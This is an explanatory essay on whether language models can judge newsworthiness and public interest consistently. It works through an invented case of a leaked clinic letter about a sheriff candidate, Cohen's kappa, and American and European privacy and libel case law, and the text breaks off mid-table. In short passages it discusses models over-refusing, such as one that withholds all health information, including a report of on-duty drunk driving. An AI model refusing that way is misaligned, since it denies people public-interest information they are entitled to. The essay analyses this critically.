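# Can language models make consistent newsworthiness and public-interest judgments?

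## What a public-interest judgment is and what consistency would mean

A public-interest judgment is a decision about whether information about a person may become public, or stay public, when a general rule would keep it private. Judges make these decisions in privacy and libel cases, editors make them before a story runs, and staff at social media platforms make them when someone reports a post. Language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini now make them too, whenever a user asks about a real person and a full answer would reveal private information.

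The general rules exist because exposure does damage. A published medical record can lead to someone losing a job, and a published home address can help a stalker find someone. But a privacy rule with no exception would also protect a mayor who takes bribes, since bank statements are private. Frost, in *Public interest*, draws on the Leveson Inquiry, which examined British press conduct and reported in 2012, for the democratic reason to allow an exception. Voters choose office holders, so they have an interest in learning when one is failing in his duties. English judges accept a somewhat wider set of reasons. Moosavian (2014), in *Deconstructing ‘Public Interest’ in the Article 8 vs Article 10 Balancing Exercise*, found three overlapping grounds in their privacy judgments: the information contributes to a debate of general interest, it stops the public from being misled, or it reveals crime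 or serious misconduct. A clause that allows disclosure on grounds like these is a public-interest exception, and nearly all the difficulty is in deciding when it applies.

### A sheriff candidate and a clinic letter

Take an invented case. A man is running for county sheriff, the elected head of a county police force in the United States. Someone leaks a letter from a clinic, which shows that he had treatment for alcohol dependence four years ago. A user pastes the letter into a chatbot and asks for a summary that names him. Four variants each change one fact:

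- Other party: he is running for the opposing party.
- Private citizen: he holds no office and seeks none.
- Twenty years: the treatment took place twenty years ago.
- On duty: the letter also shows that he drove on duty while drunk.

The candidate's party should make no difference to whether he is named. The case for naming him is weaker if he is a private citizen instead, or if the events happened long ago. It is much stronger if he drove drunk on duty, because that is a crime and he would be enforcing the law against it if he won.

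The original case is harder. A sheriff carries a gun and commands other people who carry guns, so voters could reasonably want to know about a dependence that ended only four years ago. But the letter records a man getting help, nothing in it shows that his work suffered, and other officers who read the story may avoid clinics. *Newsworthiness Guidelines for a Socially Responsible Press* (Hodgkiss, 2017) includes a guideline, taken from the journalism literature, to report an official's private activity if it affects official performance. The on-duty letter easily meets that condition, but the original letter doesn't, at least on its face.

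In the closest real case, the fashion model Naomi Campbell sued a British newspaper over a story about her treatment for drug addiction. Moosavian recounts that Campbell had told the public she did not take drugs, and that she accepted in court that the paper could correct this false claim, though without unnecessary detail. If the sheriff candidate had campaigned on a lifetime of sobriety, the argument for publication would likewise be much stronger, but a model given only the letter would not have that information. A summary could also mention the treatment but leave out the clinic and the medical details.

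### Curiosity, newsworthiness and the public interest

People who want to publish the letter might mean any of three things when they call it a matter of public interest. The least demanding is that people would read it. In 2009 an Australian television programme asked Helen McCabe, deputy editor of *The Sunday Telegraph*, what public interest her paper had served by printing photographs of the politician Pauline Hanson in lingerie. McCabe replied that the number of people who bought the paper would determine that (Ackland, 2012, *Journalism and the wonderland of public interest*). The Leveson Inquiry also heard from several British editors whose idea of the public interest amounted to what interested their readers.

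For decades, judges have refused to equate the public interest with whatever interests the public. In a 2006 libel case, *Jameel v. Wall Street Journal Europe*, Baroness Hale used gossip about footballers' wives as her example. She said that large sections of the public enjoy it, but nobody could claim a real public interest in hearing it (quoted in Spratt, 2007, *A new day in the U.K*). The word "interest" means different things in the two phrases. As Moosavian points out, the public has an interest in something when it has a stake in it or a right to it, whereas something interests the public when it holds people's attention.

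Newsworthiness is a separate idea, which in journalism describes what editors select. The textbooks that Hodgkiss surveyed list timeliness, proximity, prominence, consequence, human interest and novelty among the qualities editors look for. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) included four such qualities in a model's instructions: timeliness, impact, controversy and general audience appeal. None of the four concerns whether a story intrudes on anybody. That omission is sensible in a tool for finding leads about AI in newsrooms, but a model using the same qualities would probably score the clinic letter highly, and the score would not help decide whether to name the man. American courts also use "newsworthy" for what editors may lawfully publish, and *Courts wrestle with defining newsworthiness in privacy cases*, a guide from the Reporters Committee for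 Freedom of the Press, warns that courts often assess it differently from journalists.

Moosavian argues that the line between curiosity and the public interest is much softer than judges make it sound. The Profumo affair, a British sex scandal of the 1960s, was both titillating and important. Germany's Constitutional Court has held that entertainment also helps people form opinions, sometimes more than plain fact does. And newspapers have to sell copies to exist, so gossip helps to pay for investigations. These are fair points, but they show only that curiosity and the public interest overlap. People can be curious about the sheriff candidate when there is also a reason to name him, but their curiosity is not that reason. The private citizen's neighbours might be just as curious about his letter, and the public would still have no stake in it. Researchers can also measure the ideas separately.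 *Modeling Public Perceptions of Science in Media* (2025) treats newsworthiness, interestingness and benefit as distinct dimensions of how people see science news.

Truth is independent of all three. First Amendment Watch's *Privacy* explains that in American law truth is no defence to a claim over private facts, because the person suing concedes that the revelation is accurate but objects that it is too intimate to reveal. Conversely, after *Jameel*, a British publisher could win a libel case on a serious subject without proving every statement true, if it had reported responsibly. The lingerie photographs failed on both counts, since the woman in them turned out not to be Pauline Hanson. A clinic letter can be a forgery, and a model that reads it in a chat window usually cannot find out. Whether the letter is genuine is a separate question from whether the county should read it.

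### Where a language model meets the question

The same letter can reach a model in several ways. A voter may ask a chatbot whether the candidate has ever had a drinking problem. A reporter, or a volunteer for his opponent, may paste in the letter and ask for a summary. A platform may use a model to decide whether a post containing the letter stays up. Someone may ask an image generator for a picture of him slumped over the wheel of a patrol car, which would be an invented scene that reveals no facts about him. Years after losing the election, the candidate may ask a search engine or an AI company to remove the story, and a model may sort such requests.

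How much the model adds to the harm depends on how it gets the information and where its output goes. A person who pastes in a letter already has it, so OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, generally has them summarise or reformat text that a user supplies, including private details. This reasoning is sound when the summary is only for the user, but weaker when it goes out to ten thousand voters. Refusing can also do harm. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025), which examines models that help to produce political news, treats unduly withholding or distorting public-interest information as a human rights risk. A model that refused to summarise the on-duty letter would be making that error.

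### Rules and standards

An exception can be written as a rule or a standard. A rule, such as "no health information about named people", settles cases in advance, while a standard, such as "no unjustified intrusion", leaves the decision to whoever has the facts of the case. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to use, both for people trying to work out what they may do and for the adjudicator who judges them afterwards. This favours rules where many similar cases arise, as on a platform or in a chatbot, because the extra work of writing a rule is done only once.

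A rule's drawback is that it applies to some cases it shouldn't. The ban on health information, for example, would suppress the on-duty letter. A drafter could add detail and still have a rule, because Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. The rule might read "no health information, unless the person is a candidate and the treatment ended less than five years ago". That version would release the sheriff candidate's letter and withhold the twenty-year one, but it would also release the records of a candidate who saw a psychiatrist after the death of a child.

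Many courts and companies instead use a balancing test, a list of factors with no fixed weights. This is a standard with some guidance attached, but courts sometimes apply it as a rule. In the libel case *Reynolds v. Times Newspapers*, Britain's highest court listed factors for judging responsible journalism. Spratt reports that lower courts then treated the factors as requirements, and publishers kept losing until Lord Bingham explained in *Jameel* that the factors were pointers, not hurdles. AI developers face the same choice between rules and standards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends specific written guidance partly because it reduces variation across similar prompts, while granting that many questions of value have no single answer that everyone would accept.

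### Consistent, in agreement, correct

A model that makes these judgments at scale should be reliable, auditable and politically neutral. It is reliable if it gives the same answer when someone repeats, rewords or reorders a case, and if it agrees with careful human deciders about as often as they agree with one another. It is auditable if an outsider can see which rule or factors it applied and can check that its explanation is faithful, meaning that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision. It is politically neutral if its decision stays the same in a swap test, where a researcher changes only the candidate's party. Perceived neutrality matters too, and *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that expert standards for AI news reporting fail if people see them as the work of one political camp.

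Reliability includes both consistency, which is whether one decider judges the same case the same way each time, and agreement, which is whether different deciders judge the same cases the same way. Medical researchers measure these separately, in intra-observer and inter-observer studies. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025) illustrate the inter-observer kind with a hypothetical panel of five obstetricians who read the same 20 fetal heart traces. The number of traces each doctor calls abnormal ranges from 6 to 12, so the doctors would still disagree even if each gave identical readings a week later.

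Both measurements require the facts of the case to stay the same. A California appeals court decided in 1983 that it was not newsworthy that a student body president was transgender, and in 1984 that the sexual orientation of a man who had saved President Ford's life was of legitimate public concern. The facts of the two cases differed, and the court tied the second disclosure to a question about how Ford had treated the man, so the opposite outcomes don't by themselves show that the court was inconsistent.

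Correctness, unlike consistency, requires that the decision match the right answer. Obstetricians can eventually check their readings to some extent against the birth, but no later event will show whether a newspaper should have named the sheriff candidate. To judge that, we have only argument and clear cases on which almost everyone who thinks about them agrees, such as leaving the private citizen alone and reporting the on-duty driving.

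Even in clear cases, a decider can be consistent and wrong. A model that refuses every request involving health information would refuse the request about the on-duty letter every time, in any wording and for either party. It would pass the swap test and be wrong every time. Agreement between deciders doesn't guarantee that they are right either, because two editors who both decide by expected sales will agree very often and make the same mistake. Inconsistency, though, is always a bad sign. If a model names the candidate on Monday and protects him on Tuesday, with nothing changed, either at least one decision is wrong or the case is so close that both are acceptable and chance determines whether his neighbours find out.

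### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement flatters the people who agree, since two editors tossing coins would match on about half of all stories. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two editors judge the same stories, a kappa of 1 means they agree on every story, 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

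| | Editor B publishes | Editor B withholds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor A publishes | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Editor A withholds | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The editors agree on 40 + 30 = 70 of the 100 stories, so observed agreement is 0.70. Each publishes 55% of the time. If they chose at random at that rate, both would publish 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 of the stories and both would withhold 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, so chance agreement is 0.505. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.195 / 0.495, or about 0.39. That is "fair" agreement by commonly used labels, though the cut-offs are conventions. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. These editors disagree on 30 stories, compared with 49.5 expected by chance, which is about 61% as often.

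Kappa also depends on the mix of cases, which matters when comparing studies. Suppose both editors publish 65 stories, both withhold 5, and disagree on the other 30, with each publishing 15 that the other withholds. Observed agreement is still 0.70, but each editor now publishes 80% of the time, so chance agreement rises to 0.68 and kappa drops to about 0.06. This drop reflects a real weakness. Each editor withholds 20 stories but only 5 are the same, so whether a person gets protection depends largely on which editor handles the story. For the model that refuses everything, observed agreement with itself and chance agreement are both 1, so kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

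## How American courts define public concern and newsworthiness

Agreement between two decision-makers is meaningful only if they answer the same question. When American judges ask whether a matter is of public concern, the answer can determine whether a government employee gets her job back, how much someone must prove to win damages over a false story, or whether a newspaper must pay for printing a true one. Judges usually ask because of the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. The Supreme Court reads it as protecting speech about public affairs most strongly. The Court has relied on the phrase "public concern" for decades without settling what it covers.

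### A questionnaire in the prosecutor's office

In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled that a school board had violated a teacher's rights by dismissing him for publicly criticising how it split money between athletics and education. The Court told judges to balance the employee's interest, as a citizen, in commenting on matters of public concern against the government's interest, as an employer, in running an efficient service. School spending was clearly a matter of public concern because voters needed open debate about it to make informed decisions. The justices declined to set a general standard for other cases because employees' critical statements vary too much.

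A harder case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connick v. Myers* (1983). Harry Connick, the elected district attorney in New Orleans, wanted to transfer Sheila Myers, one of his prosecutors, to another section of the criminal court. She objected, and a senior colleague suggested that others in the office did not share her concerns. She wrote a questionnaire that night and gave it to 15 colleagues the next day. Its 14 questions covered the transfers, office rumours, morale and whether the staff trusted five named supervisors. Question 11 was whether they ever felt pressured to work in the campaigns of candidates the office supported. The senior colleague phoned Connick to report a "mini-insurrection", and Connick fired Myers.

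Five of the nine justices sided with Connick. They held that a judge must decide whether speech is of public concern from its content, form and context, using the whole record. Only question 11 qualified, because the country has an established interest in government jobs that depend on merit and not on political service. The other questions, if published, would have told the public only that one employee was unhappy. The timing also counted against Myers, because she sent out the questionnaire right after her transfer notice and the majority saw it as an attempt to gather material for a personal dispute. Question 11 required the Court to weigh her interests against her employer's, but she lost on that too, since Connick did not have to wait for his office to be disrupted before he acted.

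The trial judge had read the same 14 questions and concluded that, taken as a whole, they concerned how well the office worked, which was a public matter. The appeals court agreed with him, and so did four justices. Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that people who elect a district attorney can use information about whether his personnel decisions are damaging the office. He also argued that where or why someone speaks cannot change whether the subject matters to the public. This is a good objection, because if a local reporter had sent out the same questionnaire, nobody would have called it a personal grievance. But the majority identified a problem with Brennan's broader view. If everything that happens in a government office is of public concern, almost any complaint about a supervisor could become a constitutional case.

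The two sides largely agreed on what Myers had written but disagreed about whether its subject was her transfer or the running of an elected prosecutor's office. The test gives no way to decide which description is right. McCabe, in an *Indiana Law Journal* note, argues that courts should drop the threshold because public employees see the government at work every day and are unusually well placed to inform everyone else. Courts have kept it, and it is now at issue again in suits by public employees who lost their jobs over posts about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk.

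Suppose that a deputy gives copies of the clinic letter to his colleagues and the county fires him. If the sheriff candidate had recently beaten him to a promotion, a judge who followed *Connick* could treat the original letter as part of a private quarrel. The deputy would have a much stronger claim with the on-duty letter, because he would be exposing a crime. The *Connick* majority counted it against Myers that she had not tried to expose any wrongdoing. A language model that receives only the letter can read its content but usually has no way to learn about context such as the lost promotion.

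### The subject or the person

In libel law, too, the Court had to choose between classifying a story by its subject and classifying it by the person it harms. It ruled in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that a public official who sues over a false and damaging statement must prove that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Lawyers call this "actual malice", though it does not mean spite. Three years later the Court extended the rule to public figures. Neither ruling settled what private people caught up in public events must prove.

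*Rosenbloom v. Metromedia* (1971) concerned a distributor of nudist magazines who was arrested by police. They seized 3,000 of his books and magazines, which a local radio station called obscene in two newscasts without adding "allegedly". According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the case, a jury awarded him $25,000 in general damages and $725,000 in punitive damages, and the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $250,000. He ultimately received nothing. Brennan, writing for three justices, held that even a private person must prove actual malice if the story is about a matter of public or general interest. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Rosenbloom v. Metromedia, Inc* explains that, on this view, it did not matter whether the distributor had chosen to enter public life. The eight participating justices wrote five opinions, none of which attracted more than three votes.

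Three years later, in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Brennan's approach. Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a youth whom a policeman had shot dead. The magazine of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, falsely called him a "Leninist" and an architect of a plot to frame the policeman. The subject was plainly of public interest, so under the *Rosenbloom* approach Gertz would have had to prove actual malice. The majority held that he did not have to, because he was a private person. It reasoned that officials and public figures can usually get a correction into the press, and most have chosen a role that attracts scrutiny. Private people lack that access and have not chosen such a role, so they need to prove only some fault, such as carelessness, to recover for the harm they actually suffered.

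The majority also objected that a test of public interest would force judges to decide case by case which publications mattered to the public, and it doubted the wisdom of leaving that to "the conscience of judges". The justices wanted broad rules because separate balancing in every case would produce unpredictable results. In Kaplow's terms, they were replacing a standard with something closer to a rule.

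The new line was clearer but still left doubtful cases. Gertz had published books and served as an officer of civic groups, and the appeals court had doubted that he was a private person. The Supreme Court decided he was, partly because none of the prospective jurors had heard of him. It also recognized that some people are public figures on only one issue, usually because they have pushed themselves into a particular controversy. Justice Harry Blackmun, who had joined Brennan's opinion in *Rosenbloom*, found the new approach somewhat illogical. He supplied the deciding vote against the result he thought correct because he considered it more important for the Court to have a clear majority position.

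The U.S. Supreme Court returned to subject matter in *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders, Inc.* (1985). A credit reporting agency had mistakenly told five subscribers that a Vermont building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. A 17-year-old whom the agency paid to read court filings had confused the company with one of its former employees. The jury awarded the contractor $50,000 in compensatory or presumed damages, which can cover unproven harm, and $300,000 in punitive damages. *Gertz* appeared to forbid presumed and punitive damages without proof of actual malice. Justice Lewis Powell, who had written the *Gertz* majority opinion, wrote for three justices that this ban covered only speech on matters of public concern. He applied *Connick*'s test of content, form and context and found that the credit report was a private matter. Two more justices agreed with the outcome.

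Brennan, again in dissent, pointed out that the Court had adopted a test based on the plaintiff's status because it did not trust judges to decide which subjects were of public concern. He complained that the five justices on the other side had provided "almost no guidance" about what public concern meant. He argued that a local company's bankruptcy can affect a whole region and that federal law makes it a public record. Once more, the justices described the same document differently, some as a confidential business report and others as news about a local employer.

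Powell also relied on the report's small audience of five subscribers, who had agreed not to pass it on. Brennan could not tell how much this affected the result, and he thought it paradoxical to give a damaging statement more protection when it reaches more people and can therefore do more harm. Audience size matters for chatbots because they often write for one person.

Suppose the clinic letter is a forgery and a newspaper prints it as genuine. What the man it names must prove depends on which ruling applies:

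| Ruling | Sheriff candidate | Private citizen |
|---|---|---|
| *Rosenbloom* (1971, three justices) | Actual malice, because his fitness for office is a public matter | Actual malice, but only if the story is about a public matter |
| *Gertz* (1974) | Actual malice, because he is seeking office | At least carelessness, plus actual malice for presumed or punitive damages |
| *Greenmoss* (1985) | Actual malice, as before | As in 1974, but without actual malice for presumed or punitive damages if the story is about a private matter |

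The candidate's position never changes, but the private citizen's claim now depends on both who he is and what the story is about. A model that learned only the public figure test would get part of American libel law right but have no way to handle the rest.

### Funeral pickets and a circular definition

The U.S. Supreme Court made its fullest attempt to define public concern in *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011). Members of the Westboro Baptist Church had picketed nearly 600 funerals to spread their belief that God punishes America for tolerating homosexuality. Seven of them picketed the funeral of Matthew Snyder, a marine who had died in Iraq, with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". They stood on public land about 1,000 feet from the funeral church, followed police instructions and finished before the service began. Snyder's father sued for emotional distress, and a jury awarded him $2.9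 million in compensation and $8 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced the punitive damages to $2.1 million.

The Court ruled eight to one that he could collect nothing, because the signs dealt with matters of public concern. Under the Court's definitions, speech is of public concern if it can fairly be considered as relating to "any matter of political, social, or other concern to the ...". It also qualifies if it is on "a subject of legitimate news interest", which the Court explained as a subject of general interest and of value and concern to the public. Whether the speech is inappropriate or controversial does not matter. The justices admitted that the boundaries of the test were still not well defined.

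Both definitions are nearly circular. The first defines public concern as concern to the community. The second relies on legitimate news interest. News can be observed, but if a subject is of public concern because it is news, and it is news because editors publish it, then a publisher can create its own defence by publishing. The word "legitimate" is meant to prevent this, but a judge must then decide which news interests are legitimate, which is the decision the definition was supposed to help with.

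Brennan had run into this problem in his dissent in *Connick*. To show that the questionnaire interested people in New Orleans, he cited five stories in a local daily, but all five were about Myers's lawsuit, which existed only because Connick had fired her. He also cited a story in the same paper about the district attorney's "plush new offices" and their shortage of modular furniture, which by the same reasoning would make office furniture a matter of public concern.

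The definitions are also circular across areas of law. The majority in *Connick* noted that the same standard, legitimate concern to the public, governs lawsuits for invasion of privacy. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP) in turn offers the definitions from the funeral case as guidance on privacy suits. Each area takes the phrase from the other, and neither specifies what counts as a legitimate public concern.

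The justices decided the funeral case by the dominant theme of the church's signs. A few, such as "You're Going to Hell", might have been about the Snyders, but most were about the country, the military and the Catholic clergy, and the church had campaigned on those subjects long before it learned of Matthew Snyder. *Freedom of Speech* (2011), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, classes the case as mixed public and private speech. Justice Samuel Alito, the lone dissenter, described the protest as a vicious verbal attack on a father who was not a public figure.

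Justice Stephen Breyer joined the majority but worried about a case much closer to the clinic letter, in which someone seeking attention for a public cause knowingly distresses a private person by revealing the most intimate details of their life. He did not read the ruling as leaving states powerless to protect the victim. So an anti-drink campaigner who published the private citizen's letter to make a point about addiction could not count on winning just because addiction is a public issue. Publishing the candidate's letter during the election would be far safer, because it bears on his fitness for office.

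### When the information is true

If the clinic letter is genuine, the lawsuit would be over private facts, where truth is no defence. Many courts take the elements of this claim from section 652D of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law by a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Gajda (2012), in *The Justices and News Judgment*, sets out its text. A publisher is liable if it gives publicity to a matter concerning someone's private life, and the matter is of a kind that

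- would be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and
- is not of legitimate concern to the public.

Publicity here means communication to the public at large, so a post that reaches ten thousand voters would count, while a summary one user reads in a chat window probably would not. Treatment at a clinic is private, and most people would find exposing it highly offensive. The candidate's case would therefore depend on whether the treatment is a matter of public concern.

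The *Restatement*'s commentary favors publishers by defining legitimate concern broadly. Its examples include accidents, rare diseases and the pregnancy of a preteen girl, and it covers subjects of "more or less deplorable, popular appeal". Another comment, which Brennan quoted in *Connick*, extends legitimate concern to facts that serve the public's amusement. This is close to saying that whatever interests the public is in the public interest, an idea English judges reject. The commentary does distinguish between people, allowing revelations about a murderer or the president that it would not allow about someone who was merely in a car crash.

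Courts have set the limits of newsworthiness in two main ways. In *Virgil v. Time* (1975), a federal appeals court looked to the customs of the community. *Sports Illustrated* had profiled Mike Virgil, a body surfer known for taking risks, and reported that he ate insects and put out cigarettes in his mouth. The court held that publicity goes too far when it becomes "a morbid and sensational prying into private lives for its own sake", as the RCFP guide quotes it, and when ordinary decent people would think the matter none of their business. The court sent the case back to a trial judge, who ruled for the magazine because the details helped to explain Virgil's daring in the water.

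This test avoids the circle because it gives the judge a standard outside the newspaper. But mores differ between places and change over time. Gajda describes an 1845 Supreme Court ruling that strongly protected a customs collector whose critics had complained about him to the president. Today an official in his position would get very little sympathy from American courts. According to the RCFP guide, jurors in different places may disagree about the social value of news and how far reporters should go. Jurors in a county that has lost several people to drunk driving might well want to know about the sheriff candidate's treatment, while jurors elsewhere might see only a man who got help. A chatbot answers people in both counties, so whoever sets its rules has to decide whose mores it should apply.

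In *Shulman v. Group W Productions* (1998), California's highest court looked for a logical connection between the material broadcast and a matter of public interest. A television crew had filmed the rescue of Ruth Shulman after a car crash that left her paralysed, and a nurse's microphone recorded her saying that she wanted to die. The court held that the broadcast was newsworthy because the rescue was a matter of public interest, what viewers saw and heard was logically related to it, and the intrusion on her privacy was not greatly out of proportion to the material's relevance. Shulman could still sue over how the crew got some of the material, including what it recorded inside the rescue helicopter, because that is a separate wrong from broadcasting it.

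The judges in *Shulman* saw that defining newsworthy as whatever the media choose to cover would be circular. It would eliminate the private facts claim, because publishers rarely print what they expect nobody to read. But defining it as what people ought to read would have judges making editorial decisions. They compromised by requiring a connection between the disclosed facts and the newsworthy subject, then deferring heavily to journalists about how to tell the story. They reserved liability for extreme cases to give the press "breathing space".

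The sheriff candidate would probably lose under this test, because a recent alcohol dependence is easy to connect to a job that involves driving, carrying a gun and commanding armed officers. He might have a better claim over the clinic's name and the medical details if a court found them out of proportion to their relevance. The private citizen would probably win, because his treatment can't be connected to any public event. A Missouri court reached a similar result in a 1942 case described in the RCFP guide. *Time* had written about a rare eating disorder and used information about a woman who had it. The court found the disorder newsworthy but not her identity.

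The test is weak because a connection is easy to invent. The California court that allowed newspapers to reveal the sexual orientation of the man who saved President Ford cited both Ford's treatment of him and the way his heroism contradicted stereotypes about gay people. The second reason would connect almost any trait that attracts prejudice to almost any good deed, so the people whom exposure would harm most would get the least protection. It could even justify naming the candidate, because his career contradicts stereotypes about people who have had treatment for alcohol.

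The term "public figure" also means different things in libel and privacy law. In *Gertz*, a libel case, the Supreme Court said that involuntary public figures must be exceedingly rare. In privacy law, as the RCFP guide explains, an accident or a crime can be enough to make someone an involuntary public figure. Shulman, for example, drew attention only because she survived a crash. A model that applied the libel definition to her case would get it wrong.

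### Old facts

American law gives little weight to the passage of time, even though time intuitively weakens the case for naming someone. William James Sidis was a mathematical prodigy who became famous at 11 and later tried hard to live in obscurity. In 1937 *The New Yorker* tracked him down and described his small room and his work as a clerk. He sued, and in *Sidis v. F-R Publishing Corp.* (1940) a federal appeals court ruled against him. The court accepted that the article was merciless. But it reasoned that the public had once wondered what would become of the boy and so had a legitimate interest in the answer, which Sidis could not end by avoiding attention.

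California's highest court took the opposite approach in *Briscoe v. Reader's Digest* (1971). Marvin Briscoe had hijacked a truck in 1956 and had since led a law-abiding life. Eleven years after the crime, a magazine article about hijacking named him without saying when it took place, and his daughter and friends learned what he had done. The court agreed that hijacking and the facts of past crimes were newsworthy. But it allowed his case to go ahead because naming a reformed man after so long did little for readers and could undo his new life.

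That protection lasted until *Gates v. Discovery Communications* (2004). Steve Gates had pleaded guilty to being an accessory after the fact to a 1988 murder and had served his sentence when a television documentary told the story in 2001. The same court held that he could not sue, because the facts came from public court records. It followed a series of US Supreme Court decisions that began with *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), which ruled out liability for a broadcaster that had taken a rape victim's name from such records. In California, a publisher can now safely report a true fact from a public court record, however old it is and however much the person has changed.

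Treatment at a clinic doesn't appear in court records, so the twenty-year letter would fall outside the rule in *Gates*. A judge who followed *Sidis* would ask whether the old dependence helps to answer a question that voters still have about the candidate, and could argue that twenty sober years have answered it. If the candidate had pleaded guilty to drunk driving twenty years ago, a newspaper could print the conviction without any balancing, even though voters might learn no more about him from it than from the letter. Anybody can apply the *Gates* rule and get the same answer, but it ignores everything that made Briscoe's case sympathetic.

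### Hulk Hogan and Gawker

In 2012 the gossip site Gawker posted 101 seconds of a 30-minute video that showed Terry Bollea, the wrestler known as Hulk Hogan, having sex with a friend's wife. Bollea had talked about his sex life in a book and on the radio. He sued for $100 million, arguing that the clip exposed private facts. Gawker answered that the clip was news.

A trial judge in Florida ordered Gawker to take the material down, but a state appeals court reversed her order in January 2014. It held that the post addressed a matter of public concern, because the affair and the tape were already subjects of public discussion and Bollea had helped to make his private life a public subject. The court distinguished the case from a 1998 California ruling against a company that wanted to distribute a sex tape of the actress Pamela Anderson and the singer Bret Michaels, reasoning that the company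 was selling the tape, while Gawker had written a report and used excerpts to accompany it.

In March 2016 a Florida jury found against Gawker and awarded Bollea about $140 million, including punitive damages. The company filed for bankruptcy within three months. It settled with him for $31 million that November, so no appeals court reviewed the verdict.

The two outcomes don't clearly conflict, because the appeals court and the jury were deciding different questions. The appeals court was reviewing an order that suppressed speech before any trial, which the First Amendment almost never permits, while the jury was deciding whether to award damages after hearing the evidence. A matter can be too important to suppress by court order and still lead to damages later. But the judges had also expressed a view on public concern, and the jury's verdict is hard to reconcile with it. The most likely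 explanation, as in Myers's case, is that the answer depends on how the subject is defined. The post was news if its subject was a celebrity's affair, which he had talked about freely, but it is harder to justify as news if its subject was the footage, because readers could have learned about the affair without seeing any of it.

That distinction also applies to the clinic letter, since a newspaper or a language model can report the treatment and leave out the rest. A yes-or-no question about whether the letter is of public concern makes this option easy to miss.

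Who decided may also have mattered. In *Snyder* the Supreme Court refused to let a jury punish speech on public matters for being "outrageous", because jurors were unlikely to be neutral about what the pickets said. In *Connick* the justices treated public concern as a question of law, which judges must examine for themselves. In privacy cases a jury often decides it, and before the trial the RCFP guide predicted that this jury's make-up could shape the result. States also differ on whether the publisher must prove that a story was newsworthy or the plaintiff must prove that it wasn't.

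### Does a vague test protect the press?

The main complaint about public concern is that nobody has defined it. Brennan made this complaint in the credit report case, and Justice Thurgood Marshall had warned in *Rosenbloom* that judges should not be deciding "what information is relevant to self-government". The legal scholar Thomas Emerson went further in 1970, arguing that making protection depend on an estimate of a communication's general interest conflicts with the very idea of the First Amendment. European courts at least work from published lists of factors, while American judges consider content, form and context without fixed weights. How a judge chooses to describe the subject can also decide the case before any weighing starts.

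Defenders of an open definition reply that it gives the press leeway. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the same reason when it said that its principles were broad so that courts would not become "inadvertent censors". Nobody in 1968 could have listed all the subjects that would matter later, and an official list would suggest that anything missing from it was forbidden. Gajda, a law professor and former journalist, argues that lower courts have grown too willing to restrict truthful stories. She thinks they should follow a century of Supreme Court decisions that define news broadly and do not limit it to what the public needs to know.

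The case for deferring to editors is similar. Editors make these decisions every day, while a judge or jury sees one story, long after publication, with the injured person present. Responsible editors also hold back more than the law requires. Gajda notes that they may leave out a politician's affair if it has little to do with his political life, and are more likely to report it if he has campaigned on family values. But a court that defers to editors would give the deputy editor who measured the public interest by sales the same benefit of the doubt as one who had thought hard about the sheriff candidate. And when a chatbot summarises the letter for a user, there may be no editor to defer to.

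The defenders are right that the law should protect a wide range of stories, but a broad test can do that without being vague. The rule on court records in *Gates* is both broad and clear, and it protects publishers better than any balancing test because they can rely on it before they print. The majority in *Gertz* wanted the same predictability when it chose general rules over case-by-case balancing. A vague test helps publishers who can afford to litigate and expect to win. The owner of a small county weekly who had read *Shulman* would probably feel safe printing that the sheriff candidate had been treated for alcohol dependence, but she might leave it out if she had also read about Gawker.

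## How European law weighs privacy against publication

The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries, protects private life in Article 8 and freedom of expression in Article 10. In *Axel Springer AG v. Germany* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that the two rights deserve equal respect. A case should therefore end the same way whether the publisher complains of censorship or the person complains of exposure. In the United States, by contrast, a newspaper that prints a true story has an advantage, because the First Amendment protects speech and the Constitution has no matching clause on private life.

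Equal respect doesn't decide any particular case, so the judges also used their earlier rulings to identify six factors for weighing one right against the other.

### A cocaine arrest at the beer festival

The case concerned a German actor who starred as a police superintendent in a popular television series. In September 2004 police at the Munich beer festival saw him make a suspicious hand movement as he left the toilets, searched him and found 0.23 grams of cocaine. The tabloid *Bild* put the arrest on its front page. The following summer it reported that he had confessed in court and been fined €18,000. Courts in Hamburg ruled for the actor over both stories. *Bild*'s publisher, Axel Springer, then took the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which ruled for the publisher by twelve votes to five.

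The table shows how the majority assessed each factor and how the same factors might apply to the sheriff candidate's original letter if his county were in Europe.

| Factor | The actor's arrest | The clinic letter |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to a debate of general interest | Some, because the public has an interest in criminal proceedings | Some, because voters are choosing an armed officer, but nothing shows that his work suffered |
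| How well known the person is, and the subject of the report | A television star; a drug offence of minor or medium seriousness | A candidate for office; medical treatment |
| Past conduct | He had discussed his private life in interviews | None known |
| How the publisher got the information, and whether it is true | Police and a prosecutor confirmed it | Somebody leaked it, and it may be a forgery |
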